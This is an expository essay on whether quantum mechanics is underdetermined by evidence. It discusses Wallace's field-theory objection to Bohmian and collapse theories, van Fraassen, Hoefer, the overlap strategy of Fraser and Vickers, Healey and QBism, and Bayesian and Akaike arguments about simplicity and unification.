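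Wallace (2023) argues that no existing Bohmian or collapse theory reproduces the predictions of these field theories, so physicists have nothing to compare with ordinary quantum field theory. He would accept a preferred frame if the theory worked. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that each side has solved its philosophical problems, including the meaning of probability in many-worlds and the tails in GRW.

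The difficulty arises because Bohmian and collapse theories can't make any prediction without describing the measuring instrument. Physicists can test general relativity with atomic clocks even though general relativity can't describe them. But Bohmian mechanics gives up the Born rule for every quantity except position, so a measurement of energy has a result only when the energy has affected the position of something large. The theory must therefore describe the process that connects the atom with the instrument's pointer. Collapse theories must do the same, because their collapses take effect only when something large is in a superposition of places.

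Position suits this purpose because it does two jobs:

- It appears in the basic laws as an exact quantity. Bohmians and collapse theorists insist on exact laws.
- It determines where large things are. A pointer's place is roughly the average place of its particles, so a law about the particles also settles what the pointer indicates.

In field theory, no known quantity is both exactly defined and closely connected to the positions of pointers. Pointers are still collections of slow particles, but "the positions of the slow particles" is only an approximate description, which applies when energies are low, radiation is negligible and antimatter is absent. A basic law that referred to those positions would be as vague as one that referred to measurement. The quantities in the basic equations are exact enough, but they are related only very indirectly to the position of a pointer, and Wallace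 doubts that averaging any of them would give the right answer.

### Three attempts to extend the theories

Dürr, Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì proposed a Bohmian field theory in 2004 that stays close to the original. Its particles obey a relativistic version of the guidance equation, and a random process creates and destroys them. Wallace objects that the guidance equation contains each particle's mass and, in a magnetic field, its charge, but in field theory an electron's mass and charge depend on the energy at which they are measured. An electron disturbs the vacuum around it in a way that partly hides its charge, so measurements with more energetic probes, which get closer, give a larger charge. The standard measure of the strength of the electric force is about 1/137 at low energies and about 1/128 in collisions at roughly a hundred times the energy of a proton at rest.

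The basic equations contain another value, the "bare" mass, which nobody can measure directly. Physicists relate it to the measured values by renormalisation. A Bohmian who puts the measured mass into the guidance equation has to choose an energy scale, and then the law is no longer exact. Using the bare mass would avoid that problem, but the Schrödinger equation for slow electrons contains the measured mass, so the particles would no longer stay distributed as |ψ|². They would also have no simple relation to the electrons that laboratories detect.

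What counts as a particle also depends on the energy. At high energies, physicists describe matter in terms of quarks and gluons, but at lower energies they have to use protons, neutrons and mesons. The boundary between an electron and the disturbance around it is partly a matter of convention. Bohmians added particles to have something definite in the theory, but in an interacting field theory particles are themselves approximate.

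Ward Struyve and Hans Westman's 2007 model instead gives the electromagnetic field a definite configuration at all times, just as Bohm's theory gives particles definite positions. The electromagnetic field is a promising choice because it behaves almost classically at large scales, but in quantum theory a classical-looking field is a particular kind of superposition of states with different numbers of photons, the particles of light. It is therefore as approximate, and as dependent on the energy scale, as the particles are. If the fields didn't interact, one could check that the definite configuration follows the classical field, but Wallace sees no reason to expect this for interacting fields.

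He considers collapse theories to be in a worse position. The most advanced, in his view, are Tumulka's relativistic GRW of 2006 and a field version of CSL that Daniel Bedingham and Philip Pearle published in 2019. Both rely on a particle description, and neither is meant as a realistic theory with interactions.

Even if one of these models overcame the other problems, another would remain. Physicists now generally regard quantum electrodynamics and the Standard Model as effective theories, accurate only above some minimum distance. The physics below that distance could take infinitely many forms without changing anything that experiments have been able to detect. An exact law for hidden particles or fields at the smallest scale would therefore concern details that nobody takes to describe the world. A Bohmian could choose one form and defend it as the truth, which would make the law exact.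 But the choice would be a guess, and the Bohmian would still have to show that the theory produces pointers.

### The sky, the spectrum and the screen

Field theory matters for underdetermination because, Wallace argues, it is needed to explain most ordinary quantum experiments, not just those in particle accelerators. His first example is the colour of the sky. Air molecules are about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, thousands of times smaller than the wavelength of visible light. Particles that small scatter short waves much more than long ones, so they scatter blue light about six times as strongly as red. Non-relativistic quantum mechanics does not describe light, so neither Bohmian mechanics nor GRW can give this explanation.

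Norton suggested to Wallace that the scattering is a classical effect that quantum theories need not explain. Wallace replies that all parties regard classical physics as an approximation to quantum physics, so there must be an underlying quantum explanation. The classical account also treats molecules as perfectly reflecting spheres, which they are not. It explains why the sky is blue, but calculating exactly how blue requires quantum electrodynamics.

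The spectral lines of atoms are a harder case for Bohmians, who often list them among their successes. Non-relativistic quantum mechanics does give the energy levels. In hydrogen, for example, two of them lie at −1.51 and −3.40 electronvolts. An electron that drops from the higher to the lower emits red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which the spectroscope registers. A Bohmian can't say that the experiment really measures the energy levels and that the light is a detail of the method, because energy levels are not positions. They affect the position of something large only through the light, which the non-relativistic theory leaves out.

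The two-slit experiment fails in another way. When physicists perform it with electrons, Bohmian mechanics covers the electrons, their wave and the place where each one arrives. But the usual detector is a phosphor screen, which flashes where an electron hits it, and the record depends on that light. This is the weakest of the three examples, because an electron that strikes the screen disturbs many other electrons there before any light leaves it, so the theory can represent some of the difference between landing places without photons. It still can't describe the rest of the process, and Bohmians themselves insist that a proper theory should describe all of it.

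Wallace then goes through the eight experiments that Maudlin, a defender of Bohmian mechanics, uses to introduce quantum theory in a 2019 book. All eight use electrons and phosphor screens, and Bohmian mechanics cannot fully account for any of them. It also cannot fully account for neutron experiments, because the detectors generally rely on radioactivity. The same is true of a 1999 experiment that showed interference between the paths of 60-atom carbon molecules, because it detected the molecules by using light to knock electrons out of them. The textbook cases that the theory can at least partly explain include the zero electrical resistance of superconductors and probably Davisson and Germer's diffraction of electrons from nickel.

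A theory of slow particles can probably also describe Stern and Gerlach's measurement from start to finish, since they let silver atoms collect on a plate until the deposit was visible. Wallace counts such cases as a small minority, though, even among tabletop experiments.

### One cross-section, followed to the record

Wallace says that anyone who disagrees can answer him with a single worked example. They would need to state a Bohmian or collapse theory exactly and use it to calculate one prediction of field theory, such as the cross-section for an electron scattering off a positron, its antimatter counterpart. A cross-section measures how likely two particles are to scatter. Physicists calculate it as a series of corrections, and Wallace asks for the calculation to one loop, the first correction at which renormalisation matters. They would then need to follow the result through the detector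 to the large-scale record. This last part could be an outline, but it would have to include real calculation.

Bohmians can reply that much of this work would be redundant. If the hidden particles or fields always keep to the distribution |ψ|², and if different records always correspond to visibly different configurations, then the theory inherits every prediction, and nobody needs to calculate the cross-section again. This is a good argument, and it is how Bohmian mechanics recovers the results for slow particles. The disagreement is about the second condition. Wallace denies that anyone has shown, for a realistic theory with interactions, that the configuration of the chosen particles or fields differs between detector readings.

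Some of the theory's defenders say that the work is already complete. Bricmont wrote in 2016 that Bohmian models obtain all the predictions of the usual field theories, and the philosopher Dennis Dieks wrote in 2017 that a Bohmian field theory is possible. Wallace answers that the inventors of the existing models they cite generally claim much less. In the Physics Forums discussion *Is Quantum Mechanics Truly Underdetermined by Evidence?*, a participant who had written a paper on Bohmian field theory complained that Wallace's emailed comments had nothing to do with the paper. The complaint may be fair, but it does not supply a calculation. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have met the challenge.

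Bohmians also question the standard they are supposed to meet. Detlef Dürr and Dustin Lazarovici wrote in 2020 that relativistic quantum theory with interactions had no coherent mathematical formulation, and that its infinities were signs of deep physical problems. On this view, it is unfair to demand a Bohmian version of something that is not yet a proper theory. Wallace replies that they ignore all the work since the 1950s. Physicists have understood since the 1970s why the infinities arise and why unknown physics at short distances doesn't spoil predictions at larger ones. But Doreen Fraser defends an approach that requires an exact axiomatic theory, and Egg, Lam and Oldofredi, in *Particles, Cutoffs and Inequivalent Representations*, conclude that her dispute with Wallace is about what a quantum field theory is.

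But even if Bohmians win that argument, the theories are still not tied. Quantum field theory's prediction of the electron's magnetism agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion, whatever the theory's mathematical standing, and Bohmian mechanics offers no prediction to match it. Wallace makes a similar point about the reply that many-worlds is incoherent. If it is, quantum field theory lacks a satisfactory interpretation, but Bohmian mechanics still can't predict the electron's magnetism.

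### Scope is not a tie-breaker

Other philosophers accept that only the unmodified formalism extends to fields, but treat this as one merit among several. Callender compares the choice to a dial, which Wallace sets to breadth of application and Bricmont sets to clarity and explanatory power. Matthias Egg concludes in a 2021 paper that because both can give good reasons for their choices, any choice is speculative.

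Wallace finds this baffling, and he seems clearly right. People consult theoretical virtues when theories make the same predictions, but whether a theory predicts the colour of the sky is a matter of fit to the data. Newton's theory of gravity agrees with general relativity for slow bodies in weak fields, and it is much simpler. Yet nobody says that the data underdetermine the choice between them, or that we should weigh the simplicity of Newton's theory against general relativity's success with Mercury's orbit. The agreement between Bohmian mechanics and quantum mechanics about slow particles is no more significant, unless there is reason to expect it to extend further.

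A defender might argue that Bohmian mechanics reproduces such a large and varied body of results, from interference to spin, that an extension to fields is probably only a matter of time. Wallace uses his list of experiments to reply that this body of results is much smaller than people suppose.

The comparison with Newton is imperfect, though, because Newton's theory predicts the wrong orbit for Mercury, while Bohmian mechanics makes no prediction about the colour of the sky. A wrong prediction gives a theory a low likelihood in Bayes' rule, but Bohmian mechanics has no defined likelihood for this evidence until somebody extends it. One could instead consider the broader hypothesis that the true theory has definite particles or fields in addition to the wave function, and agrees with quantum field theory wherever physicists have tested it. That hypothesis fits the data as well as its rival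 does, because it is defined to fit them. The odds then depend on how probable it is that such a theory exists and is true, and the obstacles Wallace describes are a reason to set that probability lower than Bohmians do.

Wallace has another reason, based on Putnam's argument for realism. If a theory incompatible with quantum field theory matched all its predictions, at least one of the two would be a miraculous success, so anyone who accepts Putnam's argument should doubt that a complete rival will ever appear. This can't reassure people who doubt Putnam's argument because such rivals are possible, since it assumes that the argument is sound. Wallace concedes that an actual rival would give strong grounds for scepticism about realism.

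### Rival research programmes

Callender suggests comparing the three approaches as research programmes, in the philosopher Imre Lakatos's sense. A research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members don't give up, and an outer layer that they revise when predictions fail. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions tend to produce new predictions that experiments confirm, and degenerating otherwise. If Bohmian mechanics is an unfinished programme, one can't reject it just because its present theories cover too little.

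Wallace agrees that this is probably the right way to see the rivals, but says that it removes most of the philosophical problem. Unfinished programmes compete in every science. Most cosmologists explain the motions of stars and galaxies by unseen dark matter, while a minority prefer to change the law of gravity. Journals were still publishing papers in this century that defended the steady-state theory, the old alternative to the big bang. Such cases show that deciding between theories takes time, and that a theory can keep some supporters long after most experts consider the question closed, but nobody infers from them that evidence can't decide.

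By Lakatos's standard, unmodified quantum mechanics has been highly progressive. Its successive developments, including relativistic equations for the electron, quantum electrodynamics, and the theories of the weak and strong nuclear forces, led to many new predictions that experiments confirmed. The Bohmian and collapse programmes have produced nothing similar. Wallace's verdict doesn't depend on which theory came first, because he would let Bohmians count as new any result that quantum mechanics had already predicted, provided that their own theory reproduced it.

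Callender objects that many-worlds adds so little to the formalism that extending it to new physics takes no effort. To someone in a rival programme, a boast about this sounds like pride in taking what others worked for. Wallace replies that thousands of physicists did that work over several generations, and that Everettians respect it by leaving the theory unchanged.

The reply is fair, but it shows that the credit belongs to the formalism. Physicists did not need to believe in many worlds to develop quantum electrodynamics, and many of them used the textbook rule to compare their calculations with experiments. Wallace accepts this when he calls the successful programme "unitary quantum mechanics" and treats many-worlds as an interpretation of it.

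### Readings that share the equations

The argument from field theory therefore doesn't count against interpretations that keep the same equations. Relational quantum mechanics, QBism and Healey's pragmatism don't change quantum electrodynamics, so their supporters can use its calculation of the colour of the sky. Many-worlds has no advantage over them in scope. Wallace explicitly sets these readings aside. He believes many-worlds is the only coherent way to understand the unmodified formalism, but he defends that belief elsewhere and doesn't rely on it here.

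Norton's method doesn't help with these rivals either. It relies on finding a part of one theory that the other does without, such as Lorentz's ether. An Everettian and a follower of Rovelli use the same equations, so there is no extra term to delete. They disagree about whether the wave function describes one world with many branches or only how systems appear to one another. Ruetsche, in *The miracles argument meets quantum mechanics*, goes further and argues that it is a mistake to impose one interpretation on a theory in all circumstances, because the same theory can merit different interpretations in different uses.

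People who accept Bell's verdict that the wave function is either incomplete or wrong also have no reason to stop developing modified theories. They think the unmodified formalism has no acceptable reading, so they need a modified theory however hard it is to build. Wallace regards this as a reasonable position for someone with those commitments. He says that, from their perspective, the work of de Broglie, Bohm, Bell and the inventors of GRW is of inestimable value because it shows that a theory without the supposed incoherence is possible, at least for slow particles. But he rejects counting a modified theory as a rival before anyone has finished it.

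## The case for not choosing

Wallace denies that quantum mechanics has any complete rivals yet. But he remarks that if rival theories really did make the same predictions, the physicist who tells curious students to "shut up and calculate" would be right. Several philosophers think the predictions do match, or match closely enough to matter, and they refuse to choose between the theories on grounds of simplicity or clarity. Not all of them conclude that physicists should just calculate. Some believe only what a theory implies about observable things, and some believe whatever the rival versions share. Others hold that the wave function never described anything, so most of the dispute rests on a mistake.

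### Believing only the observable part

Van Fraassen, who calls his view constructive empiricism, holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are all true. Realists, as he describes them, hold that science aims at literally true theories and that accepting a theory means believing it. For van Fraassen, accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate" (quoted in Arroyo and de Ronde 2022, *Realistic from Far but Far from Realism*). A physicist who accepts quantum mechanics in this sense expects about 64 per cent of the atoms to go up and uses the theory to plan experiments, but leaves open whether there are other branches or particles with definite paths.

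Van Fraassen's view is less dismissive than "shut up and calculate". He thinks that "particles always have definite positions" is a meaningful statement, either true or false, and he proposed an interpretation of his own, the one Maudlin criticised. On his view, an interpretation describes a way the world could be if the theory were true, and people can learn from it without believing it. He thinks simplicity and explanatory power are reasons to work with a theory, since a simple theory is easier to use and an explanatory one answers more of the questions people ask, but he doesn't think they make it more likely to be true.

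The conjunction rule gives some support to not choosing, since anyone who believes in the branches as well as the predictions takes on an extra risk of error, and no experiment will ever show that they were right about the branches. Refusing to set odds between equivalent theories is also less strange than it sounds. People often explain exact odds as the rates at which someone would bet, but nobody could ever settle a bet between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics in quantum equilibrium.

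Van Fraassen's caution still allows belief in ordinary things that nobody is looking at, because his rule concerns what is observable, which includes much that nobody observes. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because an astronaut close to them could see them unaided. A passenger could likewise see the spaceship beyond the cosmic horizon, so the hypotheses that it continues to exist and that it vanishes disagree about something observable. Someone who accepts the conservation laws as empirically adequate will therefore believe that it continues to exist, and can believe in the furniture in a locked room for the same reason. A rule against believing anything that we could never confirm would forbid both beliefs.

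Van Fraassen suspends belief about things too small to see unaided, such as viruses, however good the pictures from an electron microscope are. Critics find it arbitrary to go beyond the evidence for a ship that nobody on earth will see again, but not for a virus that laboratories photograph every day.

It is also unclear how his rule applies to many-worlds. If that theory is true, someone in the other branch sees a pointer at "down". If that pointer counts as observable, many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics differ about observable things, and van Fraassen can't set the dispute aside as one about the unobservable. He could answer that nobody in this branch can ever reach the other one, but nobody on earth can reach the ship either.

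### Keeping realism for the rest of science

Carl Hoefer would continue to believe in viruses and suspend belief only about the foundations of physics. In *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, Hoefer and Martí agree with van Fraassen that being the best explanation of the facts doesn't justify believing a theory. They rely instead on the many independent ways scientists can investigate the same thing. If viruses didn't exist, a dozen or more kinds of evidence would have to be misleading, including pictures from electron microscopes. Those microscopes also work well for the tiny circuits that engineers build, so a doubter would have to explain why they fail only for viruses, and that explanation would require changes elsewhere in science.

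Hoefer and Martí think that the doubter will eventually have to suppose that a demon is deceiving everyone or that the world is a computer simulation. They hold that people should believe a claim if they have a great deal of evidence for it and can doubt it only by supposing something like that. Hoefer and Martí consider this nearly a tautology, so they call their view tautological scientific realism.

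The basic facts about DNA, viruses and chemical reactions pass this test, and so does the claim that atoms consist of electrons, protons and neutrons. Fundamental physics fails it, because we can doubt that wave functions collapse without imagining a deceiving demon. Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics are available alternatives. Physicists also expect to replace present quantum theory with one that includes gravity. French and Saatsi report in *Scientific Realism and the Quantum* that Hoefer therefore recommends remaining agnostic about what exists at the quantum level and using quantum theories as instruments.

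Hoefer's boundary is better motivated than van Fraassen's because it is based on actual rival theories rather than the limits of human eyesight, but it is hard to draw. In *Knowledge of the Quantum Domain*, Fraser and Vickers object that physicists have many independent ways of studying quantum things too, such as producing them, manipulating them and tracing observable effects back to them. Engineers now use spin, for example, in electronic devices.

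The variety of evidence is therefore no reason to trust claims about viruses more than claims about quantum physics. The existence of rival theories might justify more doubt about quantum physics, but only about the claims on which the rivals differ. Hoefer accepts that electrons exist and have a certain mass. Fraser and Vickers suspect that he finds such statements safe because they are true in every reasonable version of quantum mechanics. If so, he already relies on what the rivals agree on, and could ask what else they agree on.

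### Believing what the rivals share

Fraser and Vickers explore that common ground systematically, an approach they call the overlap strategy. They want to say what people know about the quantum world, and knowing that a theory is true takes more than preferring it to its rivals. If the theoretical virtues gave Bohmian mechanics a probability of one half, and many-worlds and GRW a quarter each, Bohmian mechanics would be the most probable of the three, but nobody could claim to know that it was true.

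They answer Wallace's argument from field theory in a similar way. Even if it is reasonable to doubt that Bohmians or collapse theorists will ever reproduce the predictions of field theory, experts disagree, and to know that many-worlds is true one would have to put the chance that either group will succeed close to zero. Meanwhile, they say, people can believe what many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics and GRW all imply.

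Believing only what all three theories imply is safer than choosing one of them. Any claim they all imply is at least as probable as the statement that one of the three is true, and experiments can support that statement. Two people who prefer different theories can therefore both believe such claims with confidence.

The strategy relies on choosing broad words. Someone who doesn't know whether Alice drove to Durham or took the train can still know that she travelled there. The example that Fraser and Vickers use to test the idea is "The electron in a hydrogen atom transitions between discrete energy states." The three theories use the same calculation of the energy levels, and the other terms can be broad enough for all of them:

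- An electron is a subatomic particle with a particular mass, a particular charge and a spin of one half. Bohmians agree that electrons have charge and spin, although they think that the particle has these only through its connection with the wave function.
- A transition is a change over time from one energy state to another. Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics describe it with the same Schrödinger equation, and GRW alters the description only slightly.

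An excited hydrogen atom would stay excited forever if it were perfectly isolated. It drops to a lower level because it interacts with the electromagnetic field, so Wallace's objection about light applies here too. The claim is common ground only if Bohmians and collapse theorists can extend their theories to that field.

Another example is tunnelling, in which a particle gets through a barrier that it doesn't have enough energy to climb, as alpha particles do when they escape from a radioactive nucleus. In all three theories, a wave packet that meets such a barrier splits into a part that goes through and a part that turns back, and interaction with the surroundings then separates the two parts by decoherence. Fraser and Vickers, borrowing from the philosopher Joshua Rosaler, say that each part represents a possible result, and that an "effective collapse" makes one of them actual for a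 given observer. In GRW this collapse is a localisation, in Bohm's theory it is the particle ending up in one of the parts, and in Everett's it is the observer finding out which branch they are in.

The word "possible" also means different things in different theories. For a Bohmian, the particle could have turned back in the sense that it would have done so from a different starting position. For a GRW theorist, there was a real chance that it would turn back. For an Everettian, it did turn back in another branch.

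Following the overlap strategy does not commit someone to the Everett interpretation. Brown and Wallace's argument against Bohmian mechanics works only if the wave function alone can account for measurement results, and people who follow the strategy leave that question open.

Matthias Egg concludes from the dispute between Wallace and Bricmont that any choice between the rival theories is speculative, and he also looks for common ground. As Egg and Saatsi describe his view, the theories share an effective ontology, a set of things that are real but not fundamental and are defined by their role in quantum mechanics. Spin is one example. On this view, a Bohmian can agree that spin exists while denying that it is one of the basic ingredients of the world.

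Egg finds the common ground in textbook quantum mechanics. Fraser and Vickers think this is a mistake, because textbooks differ from one another, give the account of measurement that causes the trouble, and often simplify for teaching. They would rather take quantum phenomena one at a time and compare the best account each theory gives.

Juha Saatsi believes less than either of them. In *Scientific Realism meets Metaphysics of Quantum Mechanics* (2017), he withholds judgement on what the quantum state represents. In later work he argues that the rival theories describe even a silver atom in a magnet so differently that nobody can claim to know what spin is. But he thinks that quantum models succeed because they represent something real, and that a true and detailed explanation of their success exists, although nobody has it. Van Fraassen needn't believe that any such explanation exists, so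 Saatsi's view goes further than his, but it adds no particular claim about electrons.

### Whether the shared part is more than the predictions

Callender finds the idea of common ground tempting but doubts that the common ground contains much. To help the realist, Callender says, a claim must be distinctively quantum and must be about something unobservable, not just mathematics. In 2001 the philosopher Alberto Cordero proposed the shape of the water molecule as something on which the rivals agree. Callender replies that the evidence for water's composition goes back to Antoine Lavoisier in the eighteenth century, and that scientists could have worked out the molecule's shape from X-ray experiments and older theory, without quantum mechanics. The claim is therefore safe for reasons that don't depend on what the quantum theories share.

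Once a claim is distinctively quantum, the theories describe the world differently. Textbooks describe the electron in hydrogen as orbiting the nucleus, or as a cloud around it. In Bohmian mechanics it can stand still. In the flash version of GRW, the atom usually contains nothing, because its two particles together produce a flash only about once in 160 million years at GRW's original rate. Fraser and Vickers can accept all of this, because their claim about hydrogen concerns its energy states, not where the electron is.

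Tunnelling looked like a worse conflict. Textbooks usually treat it with an endless wave that arrives from the left, partly passes through the barrier and partly reflects. To the left of the barrier the incoming and reflected waves overlap, and the net flow is to the right. Bohmian particles move with the net flow, so they all move right, even when the textbook prediction is that a third of them reflect.

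But Callender admits that no real particle has an endless wave, and Fraser and Vickers answer with Norsen's analysis of a packet of limited length. In that case some Bohmian particles pass through and others turn back, depending on where in the packet they start. Paths in one dimension can't cross, so only the particles at the front get through. The disagreement came from the textbook's simplification of treating the wave as endless.

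Callender's most convincing example is a two-path experiment in which interpretations disagree about which way an atom went. A magnet splits a beam of atoms into an upper and a lower part, and deflectors bend the two parts towards each other so that they meet and continue to a pair of detectors. Each part seems to carry straight on after the meeting point, so most physicists would say that an atom found at the upper detector had taken the lower path. In Bohmian mechanics, it had taken the upper path. Because the arrangement is symmetrical, a particle that crossed the middle line would meet the path of its mirror image there. The guidance equation rules that out, so the particles bounce at the line instead. An Everettian would say that there was a wave on both paths and no particle on either.

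Callender's examples show that the theories disagree about where things are before decoherence, but the theories still share more than their predictions. All three imply that hydrogen atoms have energy states, whereas van Fraassen would suspend belief about whether they do. The theories agree least where the measurement problem arises, and Fraser and Vickers concede that "effective collapse" may have too little content to count as knowledge of anything unobservable.

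This thinness threatens the reason for being a realist. Putnam argued that the truth of a theory explains its success. Bohmians and GRW theorists each have a specific explanation of why 64 per cent of the atoms go up, but someone who believes only what the theories share can say only that some process selects results in those proportions. Fraser and Vickers call that explanation extremely thin at best, which leaves little for Putnam's argument to support.

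They acknowledge another difficulty, which is that the method's results depend on which theories people have already found. In 1952, Bohm's theory was arguably the only version of quantum mechanics that described the world in detail. Anyone who believed whatever the available theories agreed on would have had to believe in Bohm's particles then, and stop in 1957 when Everett published. If physicists had thought of GRW first, the same person would have believed in collapses. The method is sensible only if people have found most of the possible theories by now.

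Physicists and philosophers have searched for solutions to the measurement problem for decades, and results such as Bell's theorem limit what a solution can look like. This gives some reason to think that few theories remain undiscovered. However, few physicists took part in the search for most of the twentieth century, and new interpretations still appear. Someone who declines to choose therefore does not have to rank the known theories, but still has to judge how many remain undiscovered.

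### Explanation without hidden structure

Fraser and Vickers compare only theories in which the wave function helps to describe the world. The common ground they find shrinks if QBism and Healey's pragmatism also count as rivals, because neither QBists nor pragmatists think that the parts of a wave function describe what happens at a barrier. They think the search for a hidden process behind the 64 per cent rests on a wrong idea of what quantum mechanics does.

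Healey (2018), in *Pragmatist Quantum Realism*, says that people use a wave function for advice about statements such as "the molecule is in this region". They use it to judge whether such a statement has enough meaning to be worth considering, and then how confident to be in it. Peter Lewis, whose argument French and Saatsi summarise, gives the example of a molecule that passes through a grating and lands on a silicon surface. At the surface, decoherence makes statements about the molecule's location meaningful, and the Born rule gives each a probability. There is no such decoherence at the grating, so Healey denies that "it went through the third slit" could be true or false. He accepts that a statement about a single molecule can be both meaningful and true, so his view isn't limited to what people can observe.

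Healey still thinks quantum mechanics explains things. In his view, explaining a regularity means showing why people should have expected it and what it depends on. For example, the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the nucleus. A collapse would take the atom to an arbitrarily large negative energy, but quantum mechanics sets a lowest possible energy, about −13.6 electronvolts, so the probability of a collapse is zero. This depends on the atom consisting of an electron and a proton that attract each other electrically. Healey points out that the explanation involves no mechanism that holds the electron up.

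Healey also explains the correlations between distant measurements on entangled particles. On his account, they follow from the Born rule and the state in which a device prepared the particles, and changing the device would change the probabilities. No process has to travel from one detector to the other. Healey compares realists who want to know what happens in between to Newton, who never found the cause of gravity. Newton's law still explained the planets' orbits, and Einstein gave a more complete account more than two hundred years later. Healey therefore accepts that people may look for a deeper theory, but he rejects the claim that quantum mechanics explains nothing without one.

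QBists offer a more personal kind of explanation, in which the Born rule helps someone keep their expectations about their own experiences consistent. It explains why a person who expects certain results in one experiment should expect certain others in the next. In their view, "up" has no hidden cause, because the result comes into being when the person acts on the atom. Healey quotes Fuchs's conclusion that "reality is more than any third-person perspective can capture". Healey thinks a realist should expect physics to provide more information than this about a world that exists independently of us.

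Critics find even Healey's explanations incomplete. Lina Jansson notes that some physical facts must make one wave function the correct one to use. If the wave function doesn't represent the atom, she argues, the explanation leaves those facts unspecified. Lewis points out that the wave function gives definite probabilities for where the molecule would have landed if the silicon surface had been at the grating, so he thinks statements about the molecule's position there must have some meaning after all. Wallace notes that physicists combine several quantum theories to describe a hot gas of quarks and gluons, and he doubts that this makes sense if the quantum state represents nothing.

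These readings also take sides. Healey holds that each measurement has one objective result, which Everettians deny. He also holds that it is sometimes meaningless to talk about a particle's position, whereas Bohmians think every particle always has a position. QBists deny that any description of the world from outside could be complete, but all the descriptive theories aim to give one. Egg and Saatsi conclude that the QBist picture makes the underdetermination worse by adding another, radical metaphysical option.

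These readings make the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments favour neither them nor many-worlds. An agnostic could accept that physicists use wave functions to decide what to expect, because that is true whichever theory is right. But the further claim that the wave function describes nothing needs a separate argument, and an agnostic has no more reason to accept it than to believe in the branches of many-worlds.

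## Whether simplicity and unification are evidence of truth

Van Fraassen thinks simplicity makes a theory convenient but gives no reason to believe it. Yudkowsky thinks simpler theories are more probable. Calculation can settle part of this disagreement, because the data sometimes favour the simpler of two theories even for someone who started with no preference for simplicity.

### Fifty heads in a hundred tosses

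Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Another is that it has some unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally probable. The first is simpler because it has no adjustable parameter, and it gives exactly 50 heads a probability of about 0.080. The second gives each of the 101 possible numbers of heads the same probability, 1/101, or about 0.0099. The likelihood ratio is about 8, so someone who began with even odds should now think the fair coin about eight times as probable as the unknown bias.

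The second hypothesis can fit the data as well as the fair coin does, because it allows a bias of exactly one half. It loses because it also allows results such as 10 or 93 heads, and so has to spread its probability over every possible number of heads. The simpler hypothesis would lose if there were 70 heads. The fair coin gives that result a probability of only about 0.00002, so it would favour the unknown bias by more than 400 to 1.

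In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), the philosopher Kevin Kelly considers a general form of this argument. A simple theory can be true in only one way, and a complex theory can be true in k ways, one of which fits the data. If the two theories start with equal priors, and the complex theory's prior is spread evenly over its k ways of being true, the simple theory ends up k times as probable.

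Kelly doubts that this shows much. The version of the complex theory that fits the data explains them as well as the simple theory does, and it is less probable only because it started with a smaller prior. Somebody else could give the simple theory and each of the k versions the same prior, and then the simple theory would gain nothing. Kelly thinks no choice of priors is neutral, just as a person who treats "blue" and "not blue" as equally probable can't also treat blue, red and yellow as equally probable. There is a reason to give the hypothesis that a coin is fair a large prior, because people have tossed many coins and most were close to fair, but nobody has such a record for laws of nature.

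### Models that fit too well

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defend simplicity in another way in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They rely on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the accidents in the data as well as the pattern. A flexible enough curve passes through every point on a graph, including points that measurement errors have put in the wrong place, so it predicts the next points badly. Akaike found a way to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data of the same kind. As Kelly presents it, the score is

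log P(data given the best-fitting version of the model) − n,

where n is the number of adjustable parameters. A higher score is better.

For 50 heads, the best-fitting bias is one half, so the first term is about −2.5 for both models. The unknown-bias model has one adjustable parameter, so its score is lower, about −3.5. For 60 heads, a bias of 0.6 fits much better than a fair coin, and the unknown-bias model has the higher score, about −3.5 compared with −4.5. Yet the likelihood ratio from the first method is almost even for 60 heads, and slightly favours the fair coin. The results can differ because the first method concerns which hypothesis is true, while Akaike's score concerns which model will predict better.

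Kelly therefore thinks that Akaike's result has little to do with finding true theories. Even if God revealed the true theory, he says, it could have so many parameters that an oversimplified model fitted to the same data would predict better. Forster and Sober give a good reason to use simple models for prediction. But two theories that always make the same predictions are equally accurate, so neither can have the advantage that Akaike's score measures.

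Counting parameters also ranks the quantum theories differently from counting laws. GRW has two adjustable numbers, the rate and width of its localisations. Bohmian mechanics has an extra law, the guidance equation, but that law contains only the wave function, ħ and the particles' masses, all of which already appear in the Schrödinger equation. By this standard, Bohmian mechanics is no more complex than many-worlds.

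### Two facts about Mars

Unification can also affect how strongly the data support a theory. In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, the philosopher Wayne Myrvold says that a theory unifies two phenomena when it makes one informative about the other. His main example is the motion of Mars. Seen from the earth, Mars travels once around the sky every 1.88 years, and about every 2.14 years it moves backwards for a while.

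In the earth-centred system of Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer of the second century, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves along a large circle around the earth. Mars appears to move backwards when its backward motion on the small circle is faster than the centre's forward motion. The speeds on the two circles are independent, so knowing that Mars takes an average of 1.88 years to go around the sky doesn't help an astronomer predict that it appears to move backwards every 2.14 years. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to move backwards when the earth overtakes it. The earth completes one circuit of the sun a year and Mars completes 1/1.88, or about 0.53, so the earth gains about 0.47 of a circuit each year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.47 years, or about 2.14. An astronomer can therefore calculate either period from the other.

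Myrvold measures how much one fact q tells someone about another fact p by

I(p, q) = log₂ [P(p given q) / P(p)],

which is zero if the two are independent. The theory's unifying power, U, is the value of I if the theory is true, minus its value when nobody assumes the theory. Myrvold measures the support that evidence gives a theory by the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the theory's probability. It then follows from Bayes' rule that

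support from p and q together = support from p + support from q + U.

For example, suppose an astronomer who knows neither period thinks that 16 values are equally probable for each. Each period's observed value then has a probability of 1/16 under both systems, so neither period alone favours one system. But the pair has a probability of 1/16 × 1/16, or 1/256, under Ptolemy's system and 1/16 under Copernicus's, because in Copernicus's system the second period follows from the first. The pair therefore favours Copernicus by 16 to 1, or 4 bits, and the calculation does not assume that nature is simple.

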